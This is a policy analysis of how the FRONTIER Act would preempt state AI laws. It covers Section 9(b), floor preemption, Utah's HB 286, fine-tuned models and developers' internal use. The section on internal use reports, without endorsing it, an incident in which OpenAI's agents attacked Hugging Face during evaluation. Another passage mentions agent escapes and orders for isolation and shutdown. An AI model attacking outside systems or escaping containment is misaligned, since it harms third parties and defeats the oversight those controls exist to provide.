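Under Section 9(b), no state may "adopt or enforce" any rule that imposes "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits, and incident reporting. This ban has no time limit, unlike the one in the June draft. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets, although the word "new" could suggest that existing laws survive. Section 9(b) also mentions state registration requirements, so it would probably block New York's register too.

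States would keep four kinds of rule:

- general laws that do not target AI developers,
- rules on how deployers and users apply AI, provided they impose no duties on developers concerning development, training, evaluation or release,
- laws protecting minors,
- rules on the state's own purchase and use of AI.

This looks like a16z's line, but section 9 oddly applies it to AI models of any size. It defines a developer as anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, and its area on incident reporting covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model". If a small company's diagnostic model injured a patient, the FRONTIER Act would not require a report, because the model is far below the 10^26 compute threshold, and a state might be unable to require AI developers to report such injuries. The company could still have duties under general medical law, and a judge might limit the clause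 to frontier models because its heading mentions them. The drafters could remove the doubt by using the bill's definition of a frontier developer.

The gap could widen with time. The bill lets federal officials raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods let developers build a dangerous model with 10^25 operations, federal officials could not bring it under the Act by regulation, and section 9 would stop the states from requiring reports on it.

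Section 9(b) would also, on its face, let states impose some of the heaviest duties. A state could order developers to isolate their agents during tests, or to be able to shut down a model, because neither order requires disclosure, an audit or a report. But the section would forbid the much lighter duty of telling the state about an escape. A developer could still argue in court that an isolation or shutdown order conflicts with the federal scheme.

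### A floor instead of a ceiling

On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline of a revised bill with "floor preemption", meaning the federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more. Broadband Breakfast reports that she had not released the full text by the end of the month.

A floor requires a way to decide which law is more protective. California gives developers 15 days to report most incidents, which is weaker than the July bill's 72-hour deadline. But California's definition of a large frontier developer covers some companies that the July bill's does not. A company that has trained a frontier model, has $600 million in annual revenue and has spent $800 million on AI over three years would fall under California's definition only, so only California would make it publish a safety framework. If a court compares the two laws duty by duty,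 the company has to follow some of each. If the court compares them as wholes, it has to decide whether a shorter deadline outweighs a wider definition. Trahan's full text will have to specify which method applies.

Butler argued at the December panel that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them. The states would then have less reason to go further, and companies would get something close to a single standard. Keith quotes Schruers as saying that the goal is a harmonised national approach, not preemption "for its own sake". Butler and Schruers are closer than the argument over preemption suggests, though they would probably disagree about how strict the standard should be.

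The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and no further action by early September. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

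Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so Trahan will have to introduce hers again in January 2027. The White House has asked for a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and a law that lets states add to it may not qualify. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. The Democrats would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans, which makes Obernolte's absence a serious problem for the bill.

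### Utah's HB 286

The dispute does not divide neatly by party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of Utah's House, introduced HB 286 in 2026 with the same threshold of 10^26 operations. The bill, as described in Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan and report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days. Those developers would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

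On 12 February the White House told the majority leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary with 69.5% of the vote and plans to bring the bill back in 2027.

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, Utah could not require the safety plan or the incident reports in HB 286. It could probably still require the child protection plan, because section 9 exempts laws for minors, and protect whistleblowers, because they fall outside the three areas. Lawmakers can therefore apply the line between development and use to an actual bill. But the line alone does not easily explain why the White House called the bill "unfixable", since removing two duties would have left Utah with rules of a kind that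 the administration's own framework partly accepted five weeks later.

Fiefia accepts a similar line. At the December panel he said that states should handle children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, and that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. By that division, the core of his own bill belongs to Congress, but he introduced it because Congress has not acted. He also objected to a three-year freeze like the one in the June draft, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". OpenAI now similarly wants a federal law but backs state laws until there is one.

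On the evidence so far, Washington seems better placed than the states to regulate models that could cause a catastrophe anywhere in the country, but that seems a poor reason to remove state rules before a federal law replaces them.

### When a firm modifies somebody else's model

A line between developers and users works only if people can tell them apart. Suppose a legal software company downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on contracts. The company uses another firm's model, but it also changes the weights, as developers do.

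Under the European Commission's one-third rule, a firm that modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The rule makes some sense because the original developer has already assessed most of what the modified model can do.

The rule also has a strange result. A firm could add 3 × 10^25 operations to a model trained with 10^26 without becoming a provider, because that is less than a third of the original compute. Yet a firm that trained its own model from scratch with 1.1 × 10^25 would have to notify the Commission and manage systemic risks. The compute used for a modification is also a poor guide to how much it changes a model's behaviour, as the brief retraining in Howard's Taiwan example shows. Someone could remove a model's safeguards with just as little compute and still be only a user under EU law.

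The FRONTIER Act sets no fraction. Its definition of a frontier model counts the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The Act covers any company that has "trained" such a model, but does not specify whether a firm that fine-tunes somebody else's model has trained it. The table below shows what happens if the original training run took 2 × 10^26 operations.

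| Operations the second firm adds | EU guidelines: is it a provider? | FRONTIER Act, counting both firms' training | FRONTIER Act, counting only the second firm's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | No | Yes | No |
| 7 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If a court counted both firms' training, the legal software company in the first row would have to publish a transparency report and report critical safety incidents, though it would be far too small to register. If the court counted only the second firm's training, a company could add a great deal of capability to a frontier model without having to do either. SB 1047 had avoided this uncertainty with a separate compute threshold for fine-tuning.

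The Act's emergency powers handle modified models better. Unless it says otherwise, an order to suspend a model also covers versions fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. It would therefore reach distilled models that compute thresholds miss. But the order binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act together with them, so an unconnected person who had already downloaded the weights could keep using the model.

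### When a developer uses its own model

Internal use is harder to classify because the same company builds the model and runs it. OpenAI was using its models when its agents attacked Hugging Face, but it was using them in order to evaluate them. Howard would regulate internal use like any other deployment, which under a16z's division would leave it to the states. Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts a company that trains a model for internal use as a developer and exempts only companies that are "solely" deployers, so a state could not get around the section by calling OpenAI a user.

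California could still have sued OpenAI, as it did in November, because nuisance and unfair competition laws apply to everyone. The White House framework would not have protected the company, since it shields developers from the consequences of other people's conduct and the agents were OpenAI's own. Under the July bill, however, the state could no longer have required summaries of the risks from internal use. The summaries would go to the Commerce Department, which could pass them on to any state attorney general who asked to take part.

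Lawmakers can distinguish development from use even when one firm does both, by attaching each duty to an activity. A company would have one set of duties when it trains a model and another when it runs one, and if the two overlap, it may have to file an extra report. The overlap causes more trouble when the line between development and use also determines which government may regulate. A court can then strike down a state rule that falls on the federal side, even if no federal rule covers the same danger.

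Trahan's floor would reduce that risk, because a state rule stricter than the federal one would survive whether a judge decided it regulated development or use. Companies would still face some of the differences between state laws that a16z wants Congress to remove.
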